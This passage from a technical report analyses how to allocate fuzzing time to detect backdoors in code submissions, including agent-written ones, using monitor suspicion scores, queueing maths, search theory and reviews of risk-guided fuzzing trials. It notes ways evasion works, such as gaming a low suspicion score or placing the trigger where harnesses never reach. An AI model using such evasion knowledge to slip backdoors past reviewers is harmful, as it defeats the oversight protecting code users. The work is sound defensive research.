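Where the check runs in the workflow determines who is exposed during the search and who has to wait for it, but any backdoor the check misses stays in the code regardless.

| Place of the check | Exposure during the search | Who waits |
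|---|---|---|
| Before merging | The machines that build and run the change | The author, and anyone who needs the change |
| After merging, with automatic reversal | The shared code and everything built from it | Nobody, unless the reversal disrupts later work |
| Before release | Developers and internal systems, for up to a full release cycle | Everyone who needs the release |

Checking before the merge gives the best protection, provided the build machines are isolated and hold no passwords. The main drawback is the delay. Developers generally regard ten minutes as the longest acceptable build time, according to a survey that Klooster and colleagues cite. A coding agent can work on something else in the meantime, but the longer its change waits, the more likely the change is to conflict with other merges.

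Checking changes after they merge removes the wait, but unchecked code stays in the codebase until the check finishes. Suppose a check waits eight hours in the queue and runs for two. At 10,000 submissions a week, about 600 others arrive during those ten hours, and some may build on the suspect change. If the company deploys merged code automatically, a backdoor can go live within minutes. Reversing the change removes the code, but doesn't recover stolen data or close any other access the attacker has set up. After-merge checking suits changes with a low suspicion score and limited potential for harm.

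A single check before a release covers many submissions, which spreads the fixed cost. It can also catch tampering that never went through a submission, as in the vsFTPd attack. But an alarm may hold up hundreds of unrelated changes, and a team that deploys many times a day has no natural pause for a long check.

A team can use all three. Every change with a working harness gets a short check before merging, and changes with the highest expected harm stay blocked until a longer search finishes. Medium-scoring changes can merge while their search runs, and a nightly or pre-release run covers the whole program. Developers would probably accept most of this, since 33 of the 44 practitioners in Wolff and colleagues' survey would add fuzzing to their automated builds, mostly on each commit or overnight.

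### The queue

A two-hour check can delay a change by much more than two hours, because it may have to wait for a free machine. For one worker, meaning one machine that runs one check at a time, standard queueing theory gives the average wait as

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times s,$$

where $s$ is the average length of a check and $\rho$ is the share of time the worker is busy. The formula assumes that submissions arrive independently at random and that the length of a check varies widely around its average (an exponential distribution). At 80% load, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 4, so a two-hour check waits 8 hours on average. At 95% load it is 19, and the wait is 38 hours.

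The wait grows so quickly because a busy worker has little spare capacity to clear the backlog after a run of long checks or a burst of submissions. Agents that open many pull requests at once would lengthen the wait further.

The table compares one worker with ten workers sharing a single queue, where the next free worker takes the next submission. Each check takes two hours on average.

| Load | One worker | One worker, every check exactly two hours | Ten workers, one shared queue |
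|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| 80% | 8 hours | 4 hours | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 18 hours | 9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 19 hours | 3.3 hours |

Pooling machines helps because one long check no longer blocks everyone behind it. At 80% load, ten teams with one machine each would wait 8 hours, but only 25 minutes if they shared the machines. With a single machine, giving every check the same length halves the wait.

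A few spare machines shorten the wait considerably. Escalating 500 submissions a week for two hours each takes 1,000 machine-hours, or just under six machines running continuously. With six machines, the average wait would be about 41 hours. A seventh would reduce it to just over an hour, and an eighth to 20 minutes. Deep searches need spare capacity too. The earlier estimate of 190 cores for 500 deep searches a week leaves no slack, so the queue would keep growing. Running at 80% load would take about 240 cores.

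The team can also check the submissions with the highest expected harm first. If one worker runs at 95% load and a fifth of the submissions have priority but can't interrupt a running check, priority submissions would wait about 2.3 hours on average and the others about 47. The overall average stays at 38 hours because priority changes only the order of the checks. Low-scoring submissions from the reserved share would always be checked last, so they need their own machine time.

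Time limits shorten the wait for everyone. If the same worker stops any check that reaches four hours, about 14% of checks are cut off. The load falls from 95% to 82%, and the average wait drops from 38 hours to 6.3, because the few very long checks were causing much of the queue. The team can record the stopped checks as unfinished and put them in a separate overnight queue.

When an author updates a pull request, a queued check on the old version is no longer useful, and Google's workflow for the compression library Brotli cancels it automatically. Canceling is safe if the new check compares the latest version with the shared code and covers the whole submission. Skipping merged commits to catch up with the newest one is riskier. Klooster and colleagues warn that if the pipeline fuzzes only what changed since the previous commit, it will never fuzz the changes in skipped commits.

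## Setting the threshold and dividing the hours

A team with a queue of flagged changes has to decide which ones to check and how many hours of machine time to give each. Both decisions depend on the suspicion score $p$, the loss $L$ that a backdoor in the change would cause, and the detection curve $D(b)$ for $b$ hours of checking. The arithmetic is the same for backdoors and accidental bugs, but the relevant experiments used accidental or injected bugs.

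### When one check pays for itself

A check prevents a loss only if the change contains a backdoor and the check finds it. The team should therefore escalate a submission when

$$p \times L \times D(b) > \text{cost of the check} + \text{cost of the delay}.$$

Suppose a backdoor would cost the company $1 million and a two-hour check finds 63% of backdoors. At the prices used earlier, two hours of fuzzing with 20 minutes of set-up cost $1.12, and vetting seven alarms costs $14. If delaying the merge costs another $20, the total is about $35, and the check pays for itself at any score above 1 in 18,000. An agent-driven search that costs $970, with the same delay and chance of finding a backdoor, pays for itself at scores above about 1 in 640.

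The loss should include only damage that the check would prevent. If reviewers would catch half of these backdoors anyway, the loss is half as large and the required score doubles.

If one submission in 10,000 contains a backdoor, the average submission already exceeds the 1-in-18,000 threshold without any monitor. By that threshold, the team should fuzz every submission for two hours, but at 10,000 submissions a week that would take about 140 machines and many more reviewers. When capacity is fixed, spending an hour on one submission means giving up what that hour could have achieved on another, which may be worth far more than the $0.48 rent.

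### Most flagged changes are harmless

Let $r$ be the share of submissions that contain a backdoor, $t$ the share of backdoors that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless submissions that it flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged submission is harmful:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}.$$

If one of 10,000 submissions contains a backdoor, a monitor that flags 90% of backdoors and 5% of harmless changes will flag about 500 harmless changes and, on average, 0.9 backdoors, so only about one flagged change in 556 is harmful. Catching every backdoor would improve this only to one in 501, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would improve it to about one in 57. The false-alarm rate therefore limits how useful the monitor can be, as Axelsson argued about systems that watch for network break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty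 of Intrusion Detection*.

At these odds, it would be expensive to have a person investigate every flag. Half an hour on each of the 500 would take 250 hours a week, or about $15,000 at $60 an hour. Two hours of fuzzing on each would cost about $560, not counting the cost of investigating alarms. If the fuzzer performs as Lily did on commits, with 90% detection and 0.2% false alarms, it will send an average of 0.81 backdoors and one harmless change a week to a person for review, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. This estimate is probably optimistic for the large, messy changes that a monitor tends to flag.

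Kato and colleagues built a model to predict the days when a project's developers accidentally introduce a vulnerability, so that those days get extra fuzzing. The model caught 66% of the days when a vulnerability was introduced, but only 6% of the days it flagged were among them. They accept this many false alarms because no developer has to look at a wrong flag, so it mainly wastes computing time.

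Their threshold is harder to defend. They flagged any day with a model score of at least 0.5, the usual default, but they had trained the model on equal numbers of good and bad days, when only 2.28% of actual days were bad. After the correction for unbalanced data from the section on scoring, a score of 0.5 means a real probability of about 2.3%, so the model flagged every day it scored as riskier than average, roughly a quarter of all days. That may be the right number, but it depends on the cost of fuzzing and the size of the loss, and the 0.5 default isn't based on either.

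### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose the team has $B$ machine-hours and wants to prevent as much expected loss as possible. With the simple detection curve $D(b) = 1 - e^{-\lambda b}$, where $\lambda$ is the detection rate per hour, the task is to choose the hours $b_i$ for each submission $i$ that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i \left(1 - e^{-\lambda b_i}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i = B.$$

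After $b$ hours on a submission, a little more time there prevents expected loss at a rate of $\lambda p L e^{-\lambda b}$ per hour. If this rate is higher for one submission than for another that is also getting time, the team can do better by moving a few minutes from the lower to the higher. No such move helps once every submission that gets time has the same rate. Call that common rate $\mu$, the value of one more hour. Setting $\lambda p L e^{-\lambda b} = \mu$ and solving for $b$ gives

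$$b = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda p L}{\mu}\right),$$

or zero where the result is negative. A negative result means that even the first minute on that submission would be worth less than a minute elsewhere.

This formula comes from the hunt for submarines. Bernard Koopman worked on search problems in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) asked how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) extended the answer to searching an area. In the survey *Search Theory*, Richardson (1986) reports that searchers used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine Scorpion in 1968. Koopman assumed the same exponential detection curve as above. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) extended Koopman's solution to other curves.

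Backdoors in separate submissions are usually independent, so a clean result on one doesn't change the other scores. In the search for a lost submarine, an empty search in one area makes every other area more likely, because the submarine is in only one place. The formula is the same in both cases because the total to maximise is a sum over submissions or areas.

### A week with 1,000 submissions

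Take 1,000 submissions with equal losses, a detection rate of 0.5 per hour and 500 machine-hours. Ten submissions have a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, 100 have a 1% chance and 890 have a 0.1% chance. The expected number of backdoors is

$$10 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.01 + 890 \times 0.001 = 2.89.$$

Assume for now that the 0.1% class gets nothing. By the formula, a tenfold higher score earns an extra $2 \ln 10 \approx 4.6$ hours. If each 1% submission gets $x$ hours, each 10% submission gets $x + 4.6$, and the total is

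$$10(x + 4.6) + 100x = 500,$$

so $x \approx 4.1$. The ten most suspicious submissions get about 8.7 hours each.

One more hour is then worth $\mu = 0.5 \times 0.01 \times e^{-0.5 \times 4.13} \approx 0.00064$ backdoors. The first hour on a 0.1% submission would be worth less, at most $0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0005$, so it was correct to give that class no hours.

The searches find 98.7% of the backdoors in the top class and 87.3% of those in the middle class, but miss all of the 0.89 backdoors expected in the bottom class. In total, they catch 1.86 of the 2.89 expected backdoors, or 64%. Giving every submission half an hour catches 22%.

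*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for AI-written solutions to programming puzzles. It drops every program whose predicted risk is below a threshold and divides the time among the rest in proportion to risk. The table compares several rules on the same 1,000 submissions.

| Rule | Hours at 10% | Hours at 1% | Hours at 0.1% | Backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
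| In proportion to score | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 57% |
| In proportion to score, lowest class dropped | 25 | 2.5 | 0 | 59% |
| Equal time for the top 110 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Formula | 8.7 | 4.1 | 0 | 64% |

Dividing the hours in proportion to the scores gives too much time to the most suspicious submissions, where little is left to find after ten hours. Under the formula, doubling a score adds 1.4 hours rather than doubling the time. Almost all of the gain comes from choosing which 110 submissions to search, so a team that wants a simpler rule than the logarithm can give them equal time and lose two percentage points.

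### The budget sets the threshold

The formula itself determines the threshold in this example, because it allocates time to a submission only if $\lambda p L$ is greater than $\mu$. With equal losses, the score must be above $\mu/\lambda$, which is 0.13% here. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) describes the calculation as gradually lowering the minimum return that qualifies for effort until the total allocation uses up the budget. A larger budget lowers the minimum.

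| Machine-hours | Minimum score | Hours at 10% / 1% / 0.1% | Caught by formula | Caught with equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4% | 4.0 / 0 / 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.78% | 5.1 / 0.5 / 0 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.13% | 8.7 / 4.1 / 0 | 64% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 9.7 / 5.1 / 0.4 | 72% | 39% |

Richardson describes the same pattern in searches at sea. The best search starts in a small disc around the most likely spot. As more effort becomes available, searchers widen the disc and search the middle again.

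A fixed threshold such as 2% therefore makes sense for only one combination of budget and workload. If agents submit twice as much code and the number of machines stays the same, the threshold should rise. If half the machines are idle, it should fall.

Dividing every score by the same number changes $\mu$ but not the hours each submission gets. The assumed share of backdoors, which a team can hardly measure, therefore doesn't affect how to divide a given number of hours, but it does affect how many to buy. At a loss of $1 million per backdoor, one more hour in the example is worth about $635. If the true rate were one backdoor in 10,000 submissions, an hour would still be worth about $22, far above the $0.48 rent. The team should rent more machines until the value of another hour falls to its full cost, including the cost of vetting alarms.

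### Set-up time and slow starts

If every check needs 20 minutes of set-up, the even split leaves only ten minutes of fuzzing in each submission's half-hour, and the share of backdoors caught falls from 22% to 8%. The formula, applied to the hours that remain after 110 set-ups, still catches 63%.

Set-up also raises the minimum score from 0.13% to about 0.25%, because the expected benefit of the search has to justify the set-up time as well. A submission that only just qualifies should get about an hour of fuzzing.

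A slow start has a similar effect. In ROSA's runs on SQLite3, the chance of finding that backdoor seemed to stay near zero for half an hour and then climb. According to Richardson, putting each additional bit of effort to its best use also gives the best total when returns diminish from the start. This can fail with a slow start, because a scheduler that looks only ten minutes ahead predicts almost no gain and so doesn't begin.

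A scheduler can fix this by looking further ahead. Liu and Tong's scheduler in *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) compares blocks of different lengths and picks the one with the highest predicted gain per run. Such a scheduler could choose a two-hour block on SQLite3 even though the first ten minutes are worthless.

### When the detection rate is unknown

The worked example assumes that everyone knows $\lambda$. If the true rate is 0.1 per hour and the team plans with 0.5, it catches 32% of backdoors in its 500 hours. A team that knew the true rate would concentrate its hours on the top class and catch 39%. If half of the backdoors had a rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.9, the team would catch 50% with the original plan, although the average rate is still 0.5. Even with errors of this size, the team catches far more backdoors with its plan than with the even split.

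It matters more when $\lambda$ varies between submissions and the team can't tell which are slow. Liu and Tong's experiments isolate this problem. They fuzzed smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money, and recorded what every run found so they could replay the recordings under different ways of dividing the budget. They had two main collections, the first with 143 contracts with known flaws and the second with 350 contracts with injected flaws. Among the contracts in the first collection where the fuzzer found the right kind of flaw, half needed 27 runs or fewer, but one in twenty needed more than about 1,900.

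With an average of 100 runs per contract, equal division found flaws in 53 of the 143 contracts. A scheduler with perfect foresight would have found flaws in 74, so equal division reached 72% of the best possible result. It reached 70% in the other collection. In the 1,000-submission example, equal division reaches only about a third of what the formula achieves. The main reason for the difference is probably that every contract in the two collections had a flaw, so there was nothing to gain from suspicion scores.

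Liu and Tong then simulated schedulers with partial foresight. Knowing the exact order of the contracts, from easiest to hardest, closed 29% of the gap between equal division and perfect foresight. Estimates of how many runs each contract needed closed 78% of the gap when they were slightly noisy and 25% with four times as much noise. With eight times as much, the results were worse than equal division. A team that can estimate $\lambda$ only roughly should use the same value for every submission of a similar kind.

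Their practical scheduler predicted detection curves from the contract's code and earlier campaigns. It beat equal division by about 5% on both collections, a modest gain given that it needed a fair amount of modelling.

A submission that no harness reaches has a $\lambda$ of zero, so the formula gives it no hours no matter how high its score is. The submission stays on hold, like any other unchecked change.

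### When the scores are wrong

Suppose the monitor is overconfident, and the true probabilities for the three classes are 3%, 1% and 0.3%. The original plan then catches 29% of the backdoors, while the best plan for the true probabilities would catch 32%. The division of hours is therefore still reasonable, but the team's forecast of 64% is more than twice the share it actually catches.

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that the plan that looks best under the searcher's own probabilities can actually do worse than another plan. For example, suppose a team has five hours to divide between two submissions, exactly one of which contains a backdoor, with a detection rate of 1 per hour. If the team is 90% sure the backdoor is in the first, it would spend 3.6 hours there and 1.4 on the second, and expect a 95% chance of success.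 If the backdoor is in the second, the real chance is 75%, whereas an even split would have given 92%.

Two monitors may also disagree about where the backdoor is. A team would normally average the monitors' probabilities and then plan the hours. Hong gives cases where planning the hours separately for each monitor and then averaging the two plans gives better actual results. This doesn't always help, so testing both methods on planted backdoors makes more sense than switching outright.

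In the 1,000-submission example, the formula beats the even split as long as at least about a quarter of the real backdoors are among the 110 submissions it searches. But an attacker who can reliably get a score in the lowest class can avoid being searched. Reserving 50 of the 500 hours for two-hour checks of 25 randomly chosen submissions from that class gives some protection against this, and lowers the overall catch rate by less than one percentage point if the scores are right.

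### Unequal losses

The formula treats losses the same way as scores. A change to the login code with a score of 0.1% and a hundred times the usual loss gets the same 8.7 hours as an ordinary change with a score of 10%. Iida (1984) applied the same principle in a search model where the reward for finding the target depends on its location.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, if the team misjudges a loss by a factor of two, a submission well above the threshold gets only 1.4 hours too many or too few. The rough harm levels from the section on scoring are therefore good enough, except for submissions close to the threshold, where the same error can decide whether they get any time.

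When some backdoors would cause larger losses than others, the plan that prevents the most damage may catch fewer backdoors than another plan would. A team that reports only the share of backdoors caught will make this plan look worse than it is.

### When to stop

The team doesn't have to allocate all the hours in advance. It can keep checking a submission as long as the next hour is worth more there than on any other submission in the queue, and then move the machine to another one. The table follows a submission that starts with a score of 10% through a search with a detection rate of 0.5 per hour. The remaining score comes from the earlier formula for interpreting a clean result.

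| Clean hours so far | Remaining score | Chance that the next hour finds a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.55% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.08% |

An hour on a fresh submission with a score of 1% has a 0.4% chance of finding a backdoor. After nearly five hours without a finding, another hour on the suspicious submission has no better chance, so the machine should switch if a fresh 1% submission is waiting. If the queue contains only fresh submissions at 0.1%, where an hour has a 0.04% chance, the machine should search the suspicious submission for more than nine hours in total. If backdoors in different submissions would cause different losses, the scheduler multiplies each submission's chance by its loss.

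New submissions keep arriving, so a machine that looks free now may be needed in an hour. The team can allow for this by requiring any further hour to be worth at least last week's $\mu$. Switching also takes time, because the pipeline must save one search and load another. Richardson noted that exact solutions with switching costs were still out of reach in 1986, but reviewing each search once an hour is a sensible compromise.

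Progress during the search is a poor guide to dividing the hours. Yang and colleagues stop fuzzing a program when its coverage hasn't grown for a set time. Liu and Tong tested whether five progress signals, including recent coverage growth, predicted which contracts' flaws would soon be found. None did noticeably better than chance, and some did worse. A scheduler that favoured contracts with fast-growing coverage found flaws in 43.5 contracts on average, compared with 53.2 for equal division. Flat coverage didn't always mean the search was over. Half of the campaigns had reached 95% of their final coverage by 200 runs, but some flaws took nearly ten times as long to find.

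Stopping fuzzing on a submission should not clear it for merging. Suppose the fuzzer can reach only 70% of possible triggers. A suspicion score that starts at 10% then never falls below 3.2%, however long the fuzzer runs without finding anything. After enough clean hours, another hour of fuzzing would add almost no information, yet the submission may still be the most suspicious one in the queue. The fuzzer should then move to other submissions, and this one should go to symbolic execution, an agent-driven search or a human reviewer.

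## What trials of risk-guided fuzzing found

The allocation rules in the last section used invented scores. Between 2021 and 2026, four research projects used real risk estimates to decide how to allocate fuzzing time. All four looked for accidental bugs, mostly ones that crash the program, and none was tested on planted backdoors.

### Extra fuzzing on risky days

RAISE, which Kato and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to an allocation pipeline. It uses their model of vulnerable days, described in the last section, to decide which days get extra fuzzing sessions. A session is a normal day's fuzzing for a project.

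The data cover 15,210 project-days (one day's commits to one project) from 15 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. On 347 of those days (2.28%), developers introduced at least one vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz later found, for a total of 968 vulnerabilities. The rate is probably higher than in most projects, because Kato and colleagues kept only those of 255 repositories that had at least ten vulnerable days.

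They gave the model the 14 standard change metrics, 63 code features based on VCCFinder, and 11 measures of how much code the fuzzers had executed, including patch coverage. To imitate use on a new project, they trained on 14 projects and tested on the one left out. The table shows the results for their best type of model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable day scores higher than a randomly chosen other day.

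| Features | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change metrics | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| VCCFinder | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Coverage | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Change metrics and coverage | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| VCCFinder and coverage | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Coverage alone did better than either group of code features alone, and patch coverage was the most influential feature in the best model. The importance scores don't show whether high or low patch coverage signals higher risk. Low coverage could mean that the new code is untested. But the labels come from bugs that fuzzing found, and a fuzzer finds bugs only in code it runs, so the model may have partly learned on which days a fuzzer would succeed. That is useful for allocating fuzzing hours, but the model could give a low score to a backdoor in code that no harness reaches.

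The coverage reports also come out after the day's fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities on the day they were introduced, so some reports may include the runs that found the bug. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look better than it is. Because the score uses these reports, a team can't compute it when a change arrives, but could compute it after a ten-minute check and use it to decide which changes get a longer one.

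### Five ways to set the amount

Kato and colleagues compared five strategies for choosing how many extra sessions to run on a flagged day. The median strategy always uses the median number needed for past vulnerabilities in the other projects. The random strategy picks a number between the first and third quartiles. A third strategy scales the median by the logarithm of the number of changed lines, so if a typical day changes 100 lines, a 1,000-line day gets about 1.5 times the median. The last two use regression to predict the number, one from changed lines alone and the other from all the model's features.

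The extra sessions were simulated, not run. In the simulation, a vulnerability that took OSS-Fuzz 12 days to find is found after 12 extra sessions, so a strategy that grants fewer wastes them all.

| Strategy | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on changed lines | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Regression on all features | 18,861 | 107 | 176 |
| Median | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
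| Median scaled by changed lines | 38,334 | 213 | 180 |
| Random amount | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

Kato and colleagues favour the regression on changed lines because it needs the fewest sessions per find, and it beat the median strategy on that measure in 13 of the 14 projects they could compare. But this measure is an average, and to decide whether to run more sessions, a team needs to know how many additional sessions each additional find takes.

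| Step | Additional sessions | Additional finds | Sessions per additional find |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to regression on changed lines | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| From there to the median | 24,841 | 88 | 282 |
| From the median to the random amount | 153,060 | 69 | 2,218 |

Suppose a 24-hour session costs $11.52, at $0.48 per machine-hour, and finding a vulnerability early is worth $10,000. Moving from the regression to the median strategy is worthwhile because each additional find costs about $3,250. Moving on to the random strategy costs about $25,600 per additional find, which is more than the find is worth. After machine costs, the regression gains about $1.08 million, the median strategy $1.68 million and the random strategy $0.60 million. The regression therefore gains about $600,000 less than the median strategy, even though it has the lowest average cost.

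At 8 cents per ten-minute session, even the random strategy's additional finds cost only about $180 each, and random becomes the best of the five strategies. If the team can run only 11,000 sessions, the regression on changed lines is best.

That regression's average may be low because it assigned few sessions, rather than because it counted lines. The model flagged roughly 3,800 days, so the regression gave each about 3 sessions on average, compared with 9 for the median strategy and 50 for the random one. The first few sessions are usually the most productive. Giving every flagged day three sessions would have been a fairer comparison, but Kato and colleagues didn't test that.

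The figure of 92 sessions may also be too low. Under the simulation's rule, a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz found on the day it was introduced needs zero extra sessions, so any allocation counts as a success even though ordinary fuzzing had already found the bug. If the model flagged 66% of the roughly 156 such vulnerabilities and each flagged day got at least one session, they would account for about 100 finds under every strategy. Removing them leaves the regression with 21 finds at about 530 sessions each, and the median strategy with 109 at about 330. This rough estimate would reverse the ranking by sessions per find. The number of extra sessions per additional find between strategies would stay the same, because both totals lose the same 100 finds.

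### The missing comparison

All five strategies ran only on days that the model had flagged. The random strategy randomized only the number of sessions on those days. The simulation therefore compares amounts of fuzzing and doesn't test whether the score is worth using. Testing that would require giving the same number of sessions to randomly chosen days.

The prediction results allow a guess at how fuzzing randomly chosen days would have done. The model flagged about a quarter of all days, and these included 66% of the vulnerable ones, while a random quarter would include 25%. With the median strategy's nine sessions per day, choosing days at random would reduce finds from 209 to about 80 and raise the number of sessions per find from 172 to about 450. This assumes that vulnerabilities on flagged days are as hard to find as the others. The score probably helps, but the trial didn't measure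 by how much.

The size of the score also made no difference to the strategies once it passed the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Under the median strategy, a day with a score of 0.51 got as many sessions as a day with a score of 0.95. The trial therefore did not test the logarithmic formula.

Counting days instead of machine time adds another error. A day's fuzzing may take ten minutes in one project and many hours in another, and Kato and colleagues had no data on processor hours. Also, if a bug went unfound for 200 days until a harness reached it, the simulation treats 200 extra sessions on the first day as enough to find it, although no number of sessions would have found it without that harness.

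### What a flag is worth at one in 10,000

With a precision of 6% and a base rate of 2.28%, a flag multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by about 2.7, from 0.023 to 0.064. The true factor may be nearer 2, because random guessing had a precision of 3% in the same tests, higher than the 2.28% base rate.

If a model this good at spotting backdoors existed, and one submission in 10,000 contained a backdoor, a flag would raise the probability that a submission had one from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,700. In a week with 10,000 submissions, one of them backdoored, the model would flag about 2,400 and have a 66% chance of catching the backdoor. If the team could search only 500 of the flagged submissions and picked them at random, the backdoor would be among them 14% of the time, compared with 5% if the team picked 500 of all the submissions at random. Searching the 500 with the highest scores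 would probably do better.

That is a real improvement for almost no money, but it is a weak reason to leave the other submissions unsearched. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 90% of backdoors and 5% of harmless changes, so a flag multiplied the odds that a change was a backdoor by 18.

### Steering the fuzzer towards recent changes

A team can also use risk estimates during a fuzzing run to choose which saved inputs the fuzzer works on. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, based such a method on 23,000 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, 77% of which concerned bugs introduced by recent code changes. They report that this share rises as a project is fuzzed for longer, from 20% for the first reported bug to 92% after a few hundred reports, when most of the old bugs are gone.

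Zhu and Böhme's fuzzer, AFLChurn, favours inputs that run recently or frequently changed code. They point out that it doesn't target any single change, so it suits a nightly run over a week's merges better than a check on one submission.

Favoring recently changed code works less well when nearly all of the code has changed recently. The Linux kernel accepted an average of 219 commits a day in 2022. In *SyzRisk* (2024), Lee, Xu and colleagues adapted AFLChurn's weighting to the kernel, where it gave the median bug-introducing commit only 1.15 times the weight of the median harmless one.

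Their own method also considers what kind of change a developer made. From 146 past kernel bugs, they derived 23 risky patterns, such as changing a memory-management call. The risk of a pattern $c$ is

$$R(c) = \frac{\text{frequency of } c \text{ in bug-introducing changes}}{\text{frequency of } c \text{ in harmless changes}}.$$

SyzRisk multiplies the risks of all the patterns in a changed function. Memory-management calls have a risk of 2.77, and code leading to a `goto` (a jump kernel developers often use to clean up after errors) has a risk of 2.16, so a function with both patterns scores about 6. The weight halves every 30 days in one version and every 90 in another. With these weights, the median bug-introducing commit stood out by a factor of just over 4.

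Unlike RAISE, SyzRisk had a proper control in Syzkaller, the standard kernel fuzzer, which doesn't favour changed code. Lee and colleagues ran each fuzzer on Linux 6.0 in three seven-day rounds, with the same starting inputs. They measured speed on 13 bugs that turned up in all three rounds, whichever fuzzer found them.

| Fuzzer | Speed-up over Syzkaller | Bugs found, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Syzkaller | – | 35 |
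| AFLChurn's method, adapted to the kernel | 16% | 25 |
| SyzRisk, weights halving every 30 days | 61% | 38 |
| SyzRisk, weights halving every 90 days | 24% | 38 |

The speed-up is encouraging, but it was measured on only 13 bugs, and the times varied a lot between rounds. The 30-day version found just three more bugs than Syzkaller overall, finding 19 that Syzkaller missed and missing 16 that Syzkaller found. Some of this difference is luck, since more than half of all the bugs were missed in at least one round. But the adapted AFLChurn found ten fewer bugs than Syzkaller overall, despite being faster on the 13 bugs, so a weak risk estimate can evidently reduce coverage elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest running SyzRisk alongside ordinary Syzkaller, which would serve the same purpose in kernel fuzzing as the reserved share does for submissions.

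### Stopping when the risky code is covered

Risk estimates can also be used to end a search early and free the machine. In *Green Fuzzing*, Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023) used measures of code complexity and warnings from static analysers to train models that predict which functions are vulnerable. Their rule stops a fuzzing campaign when it has reached no new suspicious function for a set time, such as four hours, even if it is still reaching other code.

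The models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on new programs. Lipp and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,280 campaigns of 24 hours each, covering eight programs, eight fuzzers and 20 repetitions. They report that the rule stops a campaign 6 to 12 hours earlier than the usual rules while missing fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs on average.

The averages over all the settings are less impressive. In 94.3% of the campaigns that had found any bugs, the rule missed no additional bugs and saved an average of 1.7 hours compared with stopping when ordinary function coverage stalls. In the other 5.7%, it saved an average of 9.6 hours but missed at least one bug. Over 100 bug-finding campaigns, the rule would save about 215 hours and miss at least 7 bugs, or roughly 30 hours saved per missed bug. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what testing elsewhere would find in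 those 30 hours.

A team should expect somewhat worse results in practice. For each test program, Lipp and colleagues chose the model and cut-off that flagged at least 90% of the functions with known bugs while flagging as few others as possible. Nobody can make that choice for a new submission, because the bugs aren't known yet.

### From accidental bugs to backdoors

The marginal-cost method works for backdoors without changes, because it uses only the hours spent and the number of finds. A team that plants test backdoors can build the same table for its own strategies.

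Aiming at changed code should also help find backdoors, regardless of bug statistics, because a backdoor that arrives in a submission is either in the changed lines or depends on them. The same argument doesn't support AFLChurn's preference for frequently edited code, since a backdoor can be in a file that developers rarely edit.

The risk estimates are the part least likely to transfer. Kato and colleagues caution that their results mainly concern memory corruption and may not hold for flaws such as improper access control, the category that includes the "marigold" password. SyzRisk's patterns describe changes that developers find hard to get right, but adding a second password is easy. A kernel version of that backdoor might match the pattern for changed error codes, but probably little else. Green Fuzzing's models rely heavily on complexity, and the login function is only a few lines long.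 If a model rates that function as safe, the campaign can stop before the fuzzer guesses the password.

These trials also provide little evidence about how to recognise a backdoor once the fuzzer triggers it. A team could guide the fuzzer as SyzRisk or AFLChurn does, but detect backdoors by comparing system calls, as ROSA and Lily do, instead of looking for crashes. The speed-ups might then be quite different, because reaching a function sooner may not reduce the time a fuzzer needs to guess the password that triggers the backdoor.

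## When a check cannot reach the code or its trigger

A check can run for its full time and provide no information about a submission. The harness may never run the changed lines, or it may run them only with inputs that don't meet the condition guarding the harmful part. Either way, the log shows no alarm, just as it would after a thorough search of harmless code. Most of the evidence here comes from searches for accidental bugs or from small artificial puzzles, and only the ROSA and Lily results concern backdoors.

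### Harnesses that fall behind

A harness that reached most of a program two years ago may miss code that developers have added since. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used public records from October 2016 to October 2024 for the 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz that had enough data. These records covered 9,609 harness versions and about 454,000 daily coverage reports.

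Average coverage fell only slightly, even when nobody updated the harness for a long time. But about 5% of fuzz targets (the separate entry points in a harness) lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew afterward.

These averages leave out harnesses that had stopped building. For the 342 projects, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. On days without a report, a team can't tell which changed lines ran.

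Görz and colleagues also examined 322 cases by hand, most of them lasting drops in coverage of at least 5%.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Very few saved inputs, or a coverage measurement that failed partway | 158 |
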